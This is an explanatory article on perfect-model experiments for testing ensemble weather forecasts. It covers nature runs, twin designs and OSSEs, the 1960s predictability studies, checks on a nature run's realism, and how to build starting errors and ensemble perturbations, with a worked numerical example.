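# Perfect-model experiments for evaluating ensemble weather forecasts

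## What a perfect-model experiment is and why forecasters run one

A perfect-model experiment tests weather forecasts inside a computer simulation. A researcher runs a model of the atmosphere for months or years and treats the output, called the nature run, as the real weather. The researcher then starts forecasts from copies of the nature run's states that contain small errors, and scores them against the nature run's later states. The forecast model is usually the same model that produced the nature run, or a closely related one. The model is called perfect because it describes the simulated atmosphere perfectly, or nearly so, regardless of how well it describes the real one.

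The forecast model can be a conventional model, which steps the equations of physics forward in time, or a machine-learned model, which is trained on past data to predict how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Meteorologists have run perfect-model experiments since the 1960s, at first to find out how many days ahead the weather can be predicted at all.

### Why real forecasts are hard to grade

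A weather model starts from values of wind, temperature, pressure and humidity over the whole area it covers. Forecasting centres estimate these values by data assimilation, which blends the latest observations with a short forecast made a few hours before. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the atmosphere's state at the starting time. The model then calculates how the atmosphere will change from that state. A forecast's lead time is the time between its start and the moment it predicts.

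Forecasters grade a forecast by comparing it with what happened, but nobody has a complete record of that. They usually use observations and sometimes an analysis, as Schlatter notes in *Basic concept of OSSEs*, a guide to one family of simulation experiments. Observations have gaps and instrument errors, and often sample a volume of air quite different in size from a model's grid cell. An analysis has no gaps, but it already includes the observations that might have been used to check it, so researchers seldom have independent data for estimating its errors, as Masutani, Schlatter and colleagues point out in *Observing System Simulation Experiments*. Lorenz (1982) also warned, in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, that where observations are sparse, as over much of the Southern Hemisphere, the analysis is likely to resemble the previous forecast, so grading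 against it partly compares the model with itself.

The problem is worst at short lead times, when forecast error is about as small as analysis error. Privé and Errico (2013), in *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, report that earlier researchers had to leave out the first day when they compared theories of error growth with operational forecasts, because they had no satisfactory estimate of the true error for that period.

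A forecaster could not tell from even an exact score why a forecast went wrong. Every real forecast combines starting error, the difference between the state the forecast began from and the true one, with model error, which comes from the model's own faults. Moskaitis, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Identifying state-dependent model error in NWP*, observed that researchers had done very little to find the sources of model error or measure its effects. Model error can also affect the starting state. Suppose a satellite instrument reads persistently warmer than the model. An assimilation system may treat the gap as an instrument fault and correct for it when the model is actually too cold. Privé and Errico give this kind of misplaced correction as one way a method for improving the analysis (the estimated starting state) can make it worse.

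Lorenz (1965) wrote in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* that nobody really knew whether better methods would help much without adequate observations, or whether better observations would help much without adequate methods.

Errors in a forecast's starting state matter so much because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two slightly different states evolving under the same physical laws diverge until they are no more alike than two states picked at random. Observations never determine the state of the whole atmosphere exactly, so a forecaster cannot tell which of many nearly identical states is the true one, and a single forecast follows only one of them.

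*An Ensemble Forecasting Primer* (Sivillo, Ahlquist and Toth, 1997) defines an ensemble forecast as a collection of forecasts for the same moment, which forecasters regard as possible scenarios. One common way to produce the members is to add small changes, called ensemble perturbations, to the analysis and run the model from each altered state. If the members stay close together, the forecaster has grounds for confidence. If they cluster tightly but the real weather falls well outside the cluster, the perturbations may have been too small, or the model may have a fault that every member shares. These two causes are hard to tell apart with real forecasts, but a perfect-model experiment can remove model faults as a possible cause.

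### The procedure

Designs vary, but most of them come down to five steps.

1. The researcher runs a model freely for a long period, without feeding it observations. Schlatter (2006), in *Using a Nature Run as Truth Versus a Succession of Analyses*, calls the result "a separate universe". Within a few weeks its weather has nothing to do with the real weather on the same dates, which does no harm provided that its long-run statistics match those of the real atmosphere. What the researcher gains is a complete record of the truth, at least down to the size of the model's grid cells. Anything smaller is absent from the simulated atmosphere altogether.

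2. The researcher picks start dates from the nature run. Error growth differs greatly from one weather pattern to another, so a handful of dates can mislead. The real archive holds only the weather that happened, under an observing network that kept changing. A simulation can run for longer if the test needs more cases.

3. The researcher degrades the starting states, adding a starting error of known size and pattern to each. For an ensemble, each member then receives its own perturbation on top. In reality the starting error is simply whatever the observations and the assimilation left behind. The freedom has a price, which Erik Andersson of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) pointed out in NOAA's *Identical Twin NR* (2007), a record of messages among researchers planning such experiments: the results presumably depend on which error one chooses to add.

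4. The researcher runs the forecasts. This step controls model error. With the nature run's own model, in the same configuration, there is none, and with another model it amounts to the difference between the two. Nobody can switch model error off in a forecast of real weather.

5. The researcher scores the forecasts against the nature run. The errors are exact at every lead time, including lead time zero. Takemasa Miyoshi, in the same 2007 exchange, saw a use for this beyond grading forecasts. Centres rely on several scores, such as the root-mean-square error against weather balloons or against their own analyses, and it is unclear how well each represents a forecast's actual accuracy. In a simulation one can set each score beside the true error and look.

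Controlling model error can reveal effects that it would otherwise mask, as Privé and Errico found. They ran NASA's GEOS-5 forecast model against two nature runs, one from an ECMWF model and one from GEOS-5 itself, and created the starting states by assimilating simulated observations, with and without added observation errors. When GEOS-5 was forecasting its own atmosphere, the added errors raised the error of the analysed winds outside the tropics by about 40% and substantially degraded forecasts several days ahead. When it was forecasting the ECMWF model's atmosphere, the same kind of observation error made only a small difference to forecast skill, because model error dominated. Observation errors may therefore matter more to forecast skill as models improve.

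### Identical twins, fraternal twins and OSSEs

The names for the different designs come largely from work on future satellites and other instruments. To judge an instrument that does not yet exist, researchers run an observing system simulation experiment, or OSSE. They compute from the nature run what each instrument would have measured, add realistic errors, assimilate the simulated observations and start forecasts from the resulting analyses. They then compare forecasts made with today's observing network to forecasts made with the new instrument added. Because an OSSE assimilates observations, its starting errors arise much as they do at a forecasting centre, whereas a simpler perfect-model experiment adds errors directly to the true state.

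Masutani and colleagues in Joint OSSE, an international group, sort the designs by how far the forecast model differs from the nature run's model. They draw on a 1986 review by Arnold and Dey for the middle category, and Andersson also urged the group to adopt that review's definitions.

| Design | Forecast model compared with the nature run's model | Where forecast error comes from |
|---|---|---|
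| Identical twin | The same | Starting error only |
| Fraternal twin | Different, but less so than an operational model is from the real atmosphere | Starting error and a limited amount of model error |
| Full OSSE | Significantly different | Starting error, from simulated observations, and larger model error |

The last two rows differ only in degree. Andersson thought that under Arnold and Dey's definitions every OSSE the group was then planning would count as a fraternal twin, although the group called them full OSSEs. Some researchers use "fraternal twin" only for a single model run in two substantially different configurations. The table also combines two separate choices, which forecast model to use and how to produce the starting error. An OSSE can be an identical twin, as two of Privé and Errico's five experiments were. Researchers at the University of Maryland called that design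 a "perfect model OSSE".

In studies of error growth, "identical twin" and "fraternal twin" have a slightly different sense and describe a pair of forecasts. Identical twins differ only in their starting values, while fraternal twins also diverge because two different models produce them, according to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Fraternal twin integrations*. The underlying idea is the same, since one forecast in the pair can always stand in for the truth.

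Identical-twin experiments are the cleanest design, but they overstate forecast skill the most. The forecast model shares every simplification of the simulated atmosphere, so a forecast from the exact true state would reproduce the nature run. Masutani and colleagues add that a few observations may be enough to correct the starting state. Some members of the Joint OSSE group wanted to rule out such experiments as invalid. Miyoshi disagreed in an exchange that NOAA recorded, arguing that a method that fails with a perfect model has no chance with an imperfect one. This argument seems right, though limited, and it implies that a method ought to pass an identical-twin test before anyone tries it on something harder. Andersson held that the experimenter must show that the simplification suits the purpose.

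How much a fraternal twin improves on this depends on the region. Privé and Errico's slide overview, also titled *Observing System Simulation Experiments*, compares temperature errors in the middle of the atmosphere across all three designs. The fraternal twin's errors were closer to those of the experiment with an unrelated model outside the tropics, but the tropics showed no such simple pattern.

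### The twin experiments of the 1960s

The earliest systematic study of this kind was an identical-twin experiment. For his 1965 paper, Lorenz used a model atmosphere with 28 variables, which describe the flow and temperature of two layers of air in a channel, with waves of three different lengths. He ran it for 64 simulated days on a computer at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute in Oslo and treated this run as the truth. At two-day intervals along the run, he changed one variable very slightly, ran the model for two days and subtracted the original run. He did this for every variable at each of 32 starting points, which took 896 short runs. From these he could calculate how any small error would grow over each two-day period, and by multiplying the resulting matrices he could follow errors over periods of up to 64 days.

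The growth rate depended heavily on the weather pattern. Random errors shrank in four of the two-day periods and at least tripled in others. Over one eight-day period they grew less than threefold, and over another more than fortyfold. Lorenz judged that, for the globe as a whole, a forecast becomes intolerable once its starting error has grown fivefold. By that standard, a forecast could stay acceptable for two weeks from one point in the run, but for only three days from others. In his 1982 account of this early work, Lorenz reports that small errors doubled in about four days on long-term average.

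He did not put much trust in the model's timescales. Its winds and its temperature contrast between equator and pole were about twice as strong as they should have been, so everything happened too fast. It also left out small-scale weather, whose errors grow quickly, which would have made predictability decay too slowly. The next step was to repeat the exercise with the most realistic models available. In 1966, Charney and colleagues reported results for three much larger models, those of Smagorinsky, Mintz and Leith, and settled on an error-doubling time of about five days. The thesis *An Analytic Study of the Predictability* records their conclusion that the atmosphere is predictable for about two weeks. *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a first-hand recollection from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describes showing Charney plots in which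 the error stopped growing after three or four weeks.

Smagorinsky's study of 1969 used a model with nine levels and moist processes, which earlier models had left out, and its smallest errors doubled in three days. The differences between these figures are larger than they look. While errors are small they grow roughly as

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/T),

where E₀ is the starting error, t the lead time and T the doubling time. Lorenz's fivefold growth then takes about 2.3 doubling times, or 11.6 days if T is five days, 9.3 days if it is four and 7 days if it is three. On the same formula, halving the starting error extends the forecast by exactly one doubling time.

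That last inference is too optimistic for real weather. The models of the 1960s did not represent thunderstorms or squall lines, in which errors double within hours or even minutes. Lorenz calculated in 1969 that uncertainty at those small scales would spread to larger scales and, after about a day, produce errors there about as large as those already caused by poor observations. Better observations of the large scales would not remove the errors that spread from the small scales.

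Estimates of the doubling time continued to fall. Lorenz (1975) reported that studies with large global models generally found two to four days, and in 1982 he obtained about two and a half from ECMWF's operational forecasts. The doubling time in a twin experiment is thus a property of the model, and it applies to the atmosphere only to the extent that the model is realistic. If errors grow too slowly in the nature run, every forecast of it will look better than it should.

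### Questions for a perfect-model experiment

Researchers still use perfect-model experiments to estimate the limit of predictability. They start pairs of runs, or whole ensembles, from almost identical states and find the lead time at which the runs are no more alike than unrelated states. That lead time is the limit for a forecaster with a flawless model and a very good analysis, in an atmosphere that behaves like the simulated one.

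Perfect-model experiments are useful for testing ensemble methods because the true error in the starting state is known. A researcher can check whether a method's perturbations resemble the error they are supposed to represent. The researcher can also give two methods the same imperfect starting state and the same forecast model, so that any difference in the results comes from the perturbations. Masutani and colleagues list the design of ensemble perturbations among the uses of a known truth.

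Comparing different forecast models takes more care because, even if they all start from the same degraded states and are compared with the same truth, one of them may have produced that truth. Miyoshi raised this problem in 2007, when the Joint OSSE group was considering using shared simulated observations to compare assimilation systems from several centres. He noted that the nature run came from an ECMWF model, so a comparison that included ECMWF's own system would not be fair.

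## Choosing and producing the nature run

Researchers can test forecasts only on weather that the nature run contains, and the run's model determines which kinds of error those forecasts can make. A good run takes a lot of computing, so Masutani and colleagues advise research groups to share one or two, which also makes results from different centres easier to compare. In practice, researchers often start by choosing an existing run, mainly based on how closely its model should resemble the forecast model.

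### Which model produces the truth

The simplest way to produce the nature run is with the forecast model itself. This makes the experiment an identical twin, free of model error. *Using Cosmic Rays to Predict the Weather* (2025) describes such a test of an untried kind of observation, counts of muons, which are particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. One configuration of WRF, a widely used regional weather model, produced both the forecasts and the nature run, which included a tropical cyclone.

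Without model error, some instruments and methods can look less useful than they are. Masutani and colleagues give the example of an instrument that mainly corrects errors due to a model's coarse grid or simplified physics. Ensemble methods that add random variations to a model's physics to allow for model error will probably also look worse than they would in real use, because a perfect model has no such error.

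A researcher can introduce some model error by running the same model on a finer grid for the truth and a coarser grid for the forecasts, which then have errors from whatever the coarse grid leaves out. But the two versions still share most of their physics, so a fault in the treatment of clouds, for example, will affect both and never show up as an error. Masutani and colleagues also object that, in studies of future satellites, the coarse version may be obsolete before the satellite flies.

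A nature run from another centre's model is a harder test, but it mixes starting error and model error together again. In *The OSSE checklist*, a guide to designing such experiments, Hoffman and Atlas begin by asking whether the nature run is "sufficiently different" from the forecast model, though they set no threshold. Even unrelated weather models share shortcomings, such as grids too coarse for thunderstorms, so the difference between two models probably understates the difference between either one and the real atmosphere.

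Experiments that ask the same question can give different answers if they use different models. In 1969 Charney and colleagues used a two-level model to test whether winds could be recovered from a history of temperatures. They found that winds could be recovered at all latitudes, although near the equator the temperatures had to be accurate to about 0.25°C. In 2000 Halem and colleagues repeated the test with a finer NASA model that had better physics. They found that tropical winds improved as much as in the earlier study only if the temperature errors were unrealistically small. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) recount both results in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*.

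The newest option is an emulator, a machine-learned model trained on a reanalysis to imitate the atmosphere. A reanalysis, such as ECMWF's ERA5, is a consistent reconstruction of decades of past weather from observations and a model. Martin and colleagues made a nature run with a machine-learned model. Speed is a large part of the attraction. Diggikar and colleagues ran four such models for 60 simulated days at a time, and each run took half an hour to two hours, or 3 to 12 hours per simulated year.

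An emulator can serve as the truth for forecasts by the same emulator, just as a physics-based model can, but its atmosphere may not behave like the real one. Diggikar and colleagues fed emulators correct values of one variable, such as temperature, and measured how much the other variables improved. By their overall measure, the effect ranged from 20.5% for GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, so the models had evidently learned different links between temperature and wind. Emulators trained on the same reanalysis may also inherit its faults, which would make them less independent than their different designs suggest.

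### One long forecast or a series of analyses

Schlatter argued in 2006 against using a series of analyses, which forecasting centres produce several times a day, as the truth. In a free-running forecast, each state follows from the one before under the model's own equations. A series of analyses lacks this continuity because new observations shift the state at each analysis, and the model continues from a slightly different place. Each analysis may be a state that the model could reach, but successive analyses "all lie on different model trajectories".

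The jumps between successive analyses affect forecast scores. A perfect model started from the true state would match a free-running truth exactly. If the truth is a series of analyses, the same forecast becomes wrong at the next adjustment, and the score mixes that jump with real forecast error. The jumps also depend on where the observing network was dense and on any instrument biases.

Hoffman and Atlas warn most strongly against using a reanalysis as the nature run. Where observations are missing, a reanalysis is essentially a short forecast, so simulated observations drawn from it there add no new information. The experiment would therefore underestimate the value of a new instrument in those places. In their view, such an experiment "is not really an OSSE" and cannot measure an instrument's value.

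Diggikar and colleagues nevertheless chose reanalyses as their truth. They reasoned that a reanalysis stays close to the weather that occurred because it takes in real observations at every step. They also noted that they could match the truth to each model's training data, using ERA5 for three models and NASA's reanalysis, MERRA-2, for Prithvi WxC. Each model ran freely for 30 days, until its errors had stopped growing. For the next 30 days, the researchers overwrote one variable with reanalysis values every six hours and checked whether the other variables improved.

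The choice seems sound for that purpose, because the jumps between analyses are small compared with the error of a forecast that no longer depends on its starting state. It would be a poor choice for judging an ensemble's spread on the first day, when the true errors may be no larger than the jumps. The results may also depend on each model having received the kind of data it was trained on. Diggikar and colleagues designed a test of this with data from a different reanalysis, but have not yet reported its results.

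One compromise is to make the nature run follow the real weather of particular dates. NASA's DaSilva describes a later version of the agency's nature run, with full atmospheric chemistry, whose weather follows the MERRA-2 reanalysis. Researchers can therefore check its chemistry against measurements from particular field campaigns. Another compromise, which Hoffman and Atlas call a Quick OSSE, is to use a single short forecast as the truth. Researchers can then study one real storm closely, but they cannot draw statistical conclusions from one case.

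### Nature runs available to researchers

ECMWF produced the nature run for the Joint OSSE group, a 13-month forecast that started from the real analysis for 1 May 2005 (Andersson and Masutani, 2010, *Collaboration on Observing System Simulation Experiments (Joint OSSE)*). NASA then made a two-year run with a non-hydrostatic version of its GEOS-5 model (Putman, Suarez and colleagues, 2014, *A 7-km Non-Hydrostatic Global Mesoscale Simulation*). This version calculates the vertical acceleration of air directly, so it can treat strong updraughts more realistically. The run has 72 layers, according to NASA's file specification.

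ECMWF's later run, ECO1280, has about the same grid spacing as the centre's operational forecasts. *ECMWF Nature Run* (Hoffman, Partain and colleagues, 2018) documents its contents and faults. ECMWF also worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States on an experimental run with a grid spacing close to 1 km. *IFS NR Data Hackathon*, an announcement from the laboratory's computing centre, OLCF, describes that run.

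*Multi-decadal high-resolution historical simulations with the ECMWF global atmosphere model* (Aengenheyster, Roberts and colleagues, August 2026) presents eleven free-running simulations of 1980 to 2023, the most versatile recent set. Although the simulations were made for climate research, they have most of what a nature run needs.

| Run | Grid spacing | Length | Output interval |
|---|---|---|---|
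| ECMWF, for the Joint OSSE | 40 km | 13 months from May 2005 | 3 hours |
| NASA GEOS-5 | 7 km | 2 years, 2005–2007 | Half an hour or less for rainfall |
| ECMWF ECO1280 | 9 km | 14 months from September 2015 | 1 hour in the first month, then 3 hours |
| ECMWF and Oak Ridge | About 1.4 km | Two seasons, from November 2018 and August 2019 | 3 hours, or 15 minutes for four extreme events |
| ECMWF historical runs | 9 km (one run) and 28 km (ten runs) | 44 years each | 6 hours |

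Other climate simulations from 2026 are even finer or longer. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) reports a 124-year global run at 2.6 km, which used about 2% of the annual computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service. Rackow, Aengenheyster and colleagues (2026) describe ECMWF's global runs at 2.8 km in *Global 2.8 km coupled simulations with the Integrated Forecasting System*. Such runs can serve as nature runs only if their archives contain enough data to start a forecast.

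### Spin-up, length and the sea surface

A nature run usually starts from a real analysis. Its first weeks are unsuitable as truth because the simulated weather still resembles the real weather of those dates and because the model is drifting from the real climate towards its own. This drift can be slow in the tropics. An earlier ECMWF run, made for the OSSEs of the 1990s, lasted only a month. Masutani and colleagues report that its tropics drifted away from the analyses for several weeks, so nobody could use it to judge the effect of observations there. In the Joint OSSE run, tropical rainfall decreased during the first weeks. This could mean the model produced too little rain or the starting analysis contained too much.

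Hoffman and Atlas recommend a run of at least a year after this spin-up period, covering all the seasons that matter to the question. To keep the cases reasonably independent, a researcher might start a forecast every ten days, which gives only about 36 forecasts in a year, or nine per season. A one-year run is also too short to estimate its climatology, the range of normal values for each date. Researchers need a climatology to judge whether a forecast is better than a guess from past years, and they cannot simply use the real atmosphere's, because the simulated climate differs from it.

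A short nature run also samples slow variations in the ocean poorly. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, shifts rainfall and storm tracks over much of the globe. A run of one or two years may contain one El Niño or none, so its results may not hold in other years, whereas a 44-year run samples several.

All the runs in the table take their sea temperatures from outside the model. This keeps the simulated climate close to the real one, but the simulated atmosphere cannot change the ocean beneath it. A tropical cyclone, for example, cannot cool the water it passes over. The experimenter also has to choose which sea temperatures to use in the forecasts. Using the nature run's future sea temperatures gives the forecasts information that no real forecaster has.

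The alternative is a coupled run, in which an ocean model and an atmosphere model affect each other. In 2006, Schlatter considered this ideal but thought the models were not ready. Hoffman and Atlas (2016), in *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments*, expected coupled nature runs to become necessary as forecasting centres began to assimilate ocean and atmosphere data together. Suitable simulations now exist. Ghosh and colleagues (2026) present century-scale coupled runs with a 9 km atmosphere and an ocean grid as fine as 5 km.

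### Resolution and output

The grid must be fine enough for the weather being studied. A 28 km run is probably adequate for large-scale flow a week ahead, but it would be too coarse for gravity waves, which are ripples in the air that thunderstorms and mountains send upwards and that influence winds in the stratosphere. *Using sub-limb observations to measure gravity waves excited by convection* describes the 1.4 km ECMWF run, in which waves shorter than 100 km account for about half of the momentum carried by storm-generated waves. A 40 km grid can represent few of these shorter waves.

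A finer grid leaves less computing time for a long run. The 1.4 km run covers only two seasons. In *A baseline for global weather and climate simulations at 1 km resolution*, Wedi (2020) called the first of these "only a single realisation". For a single type of storm, a regional run may be a better choice. In *Development and Validation of a High-Resolution Hurricane Nature Run*, Nolan and Bhatia (2012) used the ECMWF and WRF models to simulate one Atlantic hurricane at 1 km.

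The nature run's output must be frequent enough to start and score forecasts at the intended times, and must include all the data needed to start them. Hoffman and Atlas ask whether the user can convert the stored data into starting conditions for the forecast model. For machine-learned models, this mostly means matching levels and times. GraphCast, Aurora and Prithvi WxC each need two states six hours apart, which six-hourly output supplies. Aengenheyster and colleagues stored their runs on 19 pressure levels. These include all 13 that Aurora and FourCastNet V2 used in Diggikar and colleagues' experiments, but only about half of the 37 that GraphCast used. To run GraphCast, a researcher would have to interpolate the missing levels, which would add an error of unknown size to the starting conditions.

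A stored rainfall total or maximum temperature covers the time since the previous output, so hourly and three-hourly files hold different quantities under the same name. One month of ECO1280 takes about 4 terabytes with three-hourly output and three times as much with hourly output. ECMWF kept a restart file for each month, which it can use to rerun an interesting period and save more detail.

### Keeping the run out of training and tuning

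A forecast method must not be trained or tuned on the part of the nature run used to score it. Otherwise it may fit chance features of that weather and look better than it is. This applies to training machine-learned models, tuning physics-based ones, and smaller adjustments such as bias corrections and the size of ensemble perturbations.

The usual approach is to split the data by date. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) trained a model that combines simple physics with machine learning on ERA5 data from 1981 to 2009 and tested it on 2011. It left out 2010 because weather close to the end of the training period would have been correlated with the test data. A one-year gap removes any memory of individual weather systems, but not every slow influence, because an unusually warm or cold tropical Pacific can persist for longer.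 A run as short as ECO1280 has no room for such a gap.

Splitting by simulation is safer because two runs of the same model that start from slightly different states have unrelated weather on every date after the first few weeks. A researcher can train on some runs and test on another without any test day being next to a training day. The ten 28 km runs by Aengenheyster and colleagues can be split this way if the user discards the opening weeks, when the runs still resemble one another.

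These ten runs are not fully independent, however, because they all use the same observed sea temperatures. When Aengenheyster and colleagues averaged them, the unrelated weather largely cancelled out and the effects of El Niño became clearer. If a model were trained on nine of the runs, its training data would therefore include the atmosphere's average response to each El Niño in the tenth run, repeated nine times. This may hardly matter for forecasts of a few days, but it could inflate the scores for forecasts of several weeks. Withholding the test years from every run, as well as withholding one run entirely, would fix this. Using coupled simulations that generate their own El Niños at different times would also avoid the problem.

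A machine-learned model trained only on ERA5 has not been trained on the nature run, but some developers also train on simulations. Aengenheyster and colleagues suggest their own runs as training data and cite Aurora as a model already trained on climate simulations. A public nature run may therefore be in the training data of the model it is used to test, so researchers should check the list of training data before they start.

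### Checking that the simulated atmosphere is realistic

The first check on a nature run is to compare its average climate with the real one. Hoffman and Atlas recommend comparing the main model variables by latitude and height, as well as maps of sea-level pressure, water vapour, high-level winds and the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (about 5.5 km up). Monthly comparisons are best, because errors of opposite sign in different seasons can cancel in an annual mean.

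A nature run can match observations well on average and still have large errors in some regions. *Evaluation of the 7-km GEOS-5 Nature Run* (Gelaro, Putman and colleagues, 2015) compared the run's air temperatures over land with records from about 2,000 weather stations. Averaged over all the stations, the run was within 2 K of the observations in every month. But it was too cold in North America in winter and in Europe from April to June, and its errors may have exceeded 5 K in some smaller regions. It also differed strongly from a reanalysis in North Africa and the far north, where there were too few stations to tell which was right.

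A reanalysis can also be a misleading reference when it comes from a similar model. The ECMWF historical runs produce more rain than satellite and gauge data show, yet they agree well with ERA5. Aengenheyster and colleagues think this is probably because an ECMWF model produced ERA5 too.

Rainfall is a demanding check because it depends on many approximations at once. Gelaro and colleagues found that extremely heavy rain, 4 cm in half an hour, seemed unrealistically common in the GEOS-5 run. They also found snow falling in the tropics and in warm mid-latitude weather, probably because the model classified precipitation as rain or snow after a step that strongly cooled the air and before the step that warmed it again. At one place in Mexico in July, the snow stayed on the ground until the next day, although the air above it was warmer than 7°C.

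Storm checks compare where storms form, how they move, how strong they become and how long they last. The Joint OSSE run produced realistic hurricanes and mid-latitude storms, according to Andersson and Masutani. The GEOS-5 run was slightly too stormy in the northern winter, as DaSilva notes. In the first published check of ECO1280, *Initial Validation of the New ECMWF Cubic Octahedral Nature Run (ECO1280)*, Peevey, Malardel and colleagues (2019) compared the run's opening days with a single storm, Hurricane Joaquin, which was strengthening rapidly when the run began. The simulated track was off by about 50 km on average over three days. The central pressure fell much as it did in reality, but the strongest winds were too weak.

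That comparison tests ECO1280 as a short forecast but provides little evidence about its climate ten months later. In a presentation, CIRA (2019), the Colorado State University institute that hosts the data, proposed comparing the run directly with observations on the first day and comparing their statistics after the first month.

The nature run's variability matters as much as its average. If the simulated weather varies too little, forecasts of it will have misleadingly small errors. Researchers check variability with an energy spectrum, which shows how the wind's energy is divided among features of different sizes. *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra* compares Pangu, a machine-learned model, with ERA5 and with a physics-based model, MPAS, over ten days in July 2021. In the lower and upper troposphere, Pangu matched ERA5 at large scales but had too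 little energy in features smaller than about 1,000 km. Errors at small scales grow fast and spread to larger ones, so a nature run with too little small-scale energy might be too easy to predict. Researchers can check this by measuring its error growth directly.

Hoffman and Atlas also propose an overall test. The evaluator takes a measure of interest, such as the number of cyclones, from each of the past several years or decades, replaces one randomly chosen year with a year from the nature run, and repeats the process. If the simulated year stands out or noticeably changes the statistics, the run does not qualify as "a random draw from reality". The test is sensible but weak when the run is short, because a single simulated year can stand out by chance and a biased model can produce one year that looks normal.

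When a nature run fails a check, this rules out only the conclusions that depend on the property that failed, which often leaves other uses for the run. The GEOS-5 run produces too much heavy rain to be a good basis for testing flood forecasts, but it may still be suitable for testing forecasts of upper-level winds. Users of ECO1280 should be careful above the lower stratosphere, where the model strongly damps the flow to stop waves from reflecting off its upper boundary. In the 28 km historical runs, the Earth loses about 1.5 watts per square metre too much energy to space. The prescribed sea temperatures limit the effect of this error, but Aengenheyster and colleagues advise against using the same settings for long runs with an interactive ocean.

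Sometimes researchers can correct a fault instead. ECMWF's one-month run had too little low cloud over the oceans and too much over snow. Clouds block the laser of a wind-measuring satellite, so these errors would have made the number and locations of the simulated measurements wrong. Researchers at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction adjusted the cloud amounts before simulating the observations. The run also seemed to have too much high cloud, but the real observations were too unreliable to confirm this.

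## Making the imperfect starting states

An ensemble in a perfect-model experiment needs two separate changes to the true state, and confusing them can make the ensemble look better or worse than it is.

### Starting error and ensemble perturbations

The researcher first takes a true state from the nature run and adds a starting error, e:

imperfect analysis = true state + e.

This serves as the analysis would at a real forecasting centre. The researcher draws e once for each start date and gives every competing forecast the same imperfect analysis, because otherwise one method could win by luck of the draw. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) describes such a test in Lorenz '96, a simple chaotic model whose variables form a ring. The random errors differed between variables and between start dates but were the same for every model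 configuration.

To make an ensemble, the forecaster then adds a different perturbation, p, to the imperfect analysis for each member:

member's starting state = true state + e + p.

The perturbations are the forecaster's guess at what the starting error e might look like. Competing methods may use different perturbations, because these are part of the forecasting method, but they must all be tested with the same starting errors, which are part of the experiment.

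Some methods can produce an ensemble from an imperfect state without further perturbations. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, gave the same imperfect states to two machine-learned models. One can generate many different forecasts from a single state. The other, DLESyM, always produces the same forecast from the same state, so the researchers added further perturbations around each imperfect state to get an ensemble.

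A perturbed member usually starts further from the truth than the imperfect analysis does, because the perturbation p is unrelated to the analysis error e. If both have a typical size of 20, the member's error is typically √(20² + 20²), or about 28. Forecasters accept this larger error because they want the members to show the range of possible outcomes.

### A worked example with one variable

Suppose the weather is a single number, and any error in it grows fourfold by the time of the forecast. The starting error has mean zero and standard deviation 20. Each of ten members gets an independent perturbation with mean zero and standard deviation s.

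A member with perturbation p ends up 4(e + p) away from the truth. The ensemble mean ends up 4(e + p̄) away, where p̄ is the average of the ten perturbations. Averaging ten independent numbers divides their variance by ten, so the mean-square error of the ensemble mean is

4² × (20² + s²/10).

All the members share e, so they differ from one another only through their perturbations, and the spread is 4s. (This uses the standard sample estimate, which divides by nine instead of ten.)

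With perturbations of 20, the RMSE is √(16 × 440), or about 84, and the spread is 80. With perturbations of 10, the RMSE is √(16 × 410), or about 81, and the spread is 40.

| Size of perturbations (s) | RMSE of ensemble mean | Spread | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 81 | 40 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 84 | 80 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 95 | 160 | 1.69 |

Halving the perturbations from 20 to 10 halves the spread but barely changes the ensemble mean's RMSE. Every member contains the same starting error, so averaging the members cannot remove it. The perturbations affect the RMSE only because ten of them do not average out exactly. With hundreds of members, the RMSE would be close to 80 in every row. The RMSE is therefore a poor guide to whether the perturbations are the right size. The spread-skill ratio is a much better guide, and it is slightly below one at s = 20 only because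 the ensemble is small.

If the researcher forgets the starting error and perturbs the true state directly, the RMSE in the example with s = 20 is 4 × 20/√10, or about 25, while the spread is still 80. The ensemble then looks three times too wide, even though its perturbations are the right size for a forecaster who does not know the truth. Shrinking them to correct this would make the ensemble overconfident in real use.

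A full model behaves like the linear example while the starting error dominates. When Martin and colleagues enlarged the perturbations around DLESyM's imperfect starting states, the spread a week ahead increased but the error did not fall meaningfully. In longer forecasts, an ensemble can do better than the linear example suggests. Once errors are large, they stop growing in proportion to their size, and the members begin to differ in unpredictable details. Averaging smooths out these details, so the ensemble mean can become more accurate than a single unperturbed forecast.

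### Random noise

The simplest way to make a starting error or a perturbation is to use uncorrelated noise, also called white noise. The researcher draws an independent random number for each variable at each grid point, multiplies it by the desired error size and adds it to the state. This takes a few lines of code, but the result looks little like a real analysis error. Real errors at neighbouring points tend to have the same sign, because an observation affects the analysis over a wide area, as does a mistake in the short forecast that the analysis started from. White noise also almost cancels out over a large region, which leaves the large-scale flow nearly correct.

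Correlated noise avoids this problem. The researcher chooses how similar the errors at two points should be, depending on the distance d between them. A common choice is the Matérn covariance:

C(d) = σ² × [2^(1−ν) / Γ(ν)] × (√(2ν) d/ℓ)^ν × K_ν(√(2ν) d/ℓ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, ℓ the length scale and ν a number that sets how smooth the field is. Γ is the gamma function and K_ν a modified Bessel function, both of which are available in standard software. For some values of ν the formula becomes simple. With ν = 1/2 it is σ² exp(−d/ℓ), which gives a rough field, and with ν = 3/2 it is

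C(d) = σ² × (1 + √3 d/ℓ) × exp(−√3 d/ℓ).

If ℓ is 500 km, this smoother version gives a correlation of 0.48 between points 500 km apart and less than 0.01 between points 2,000 km apart.

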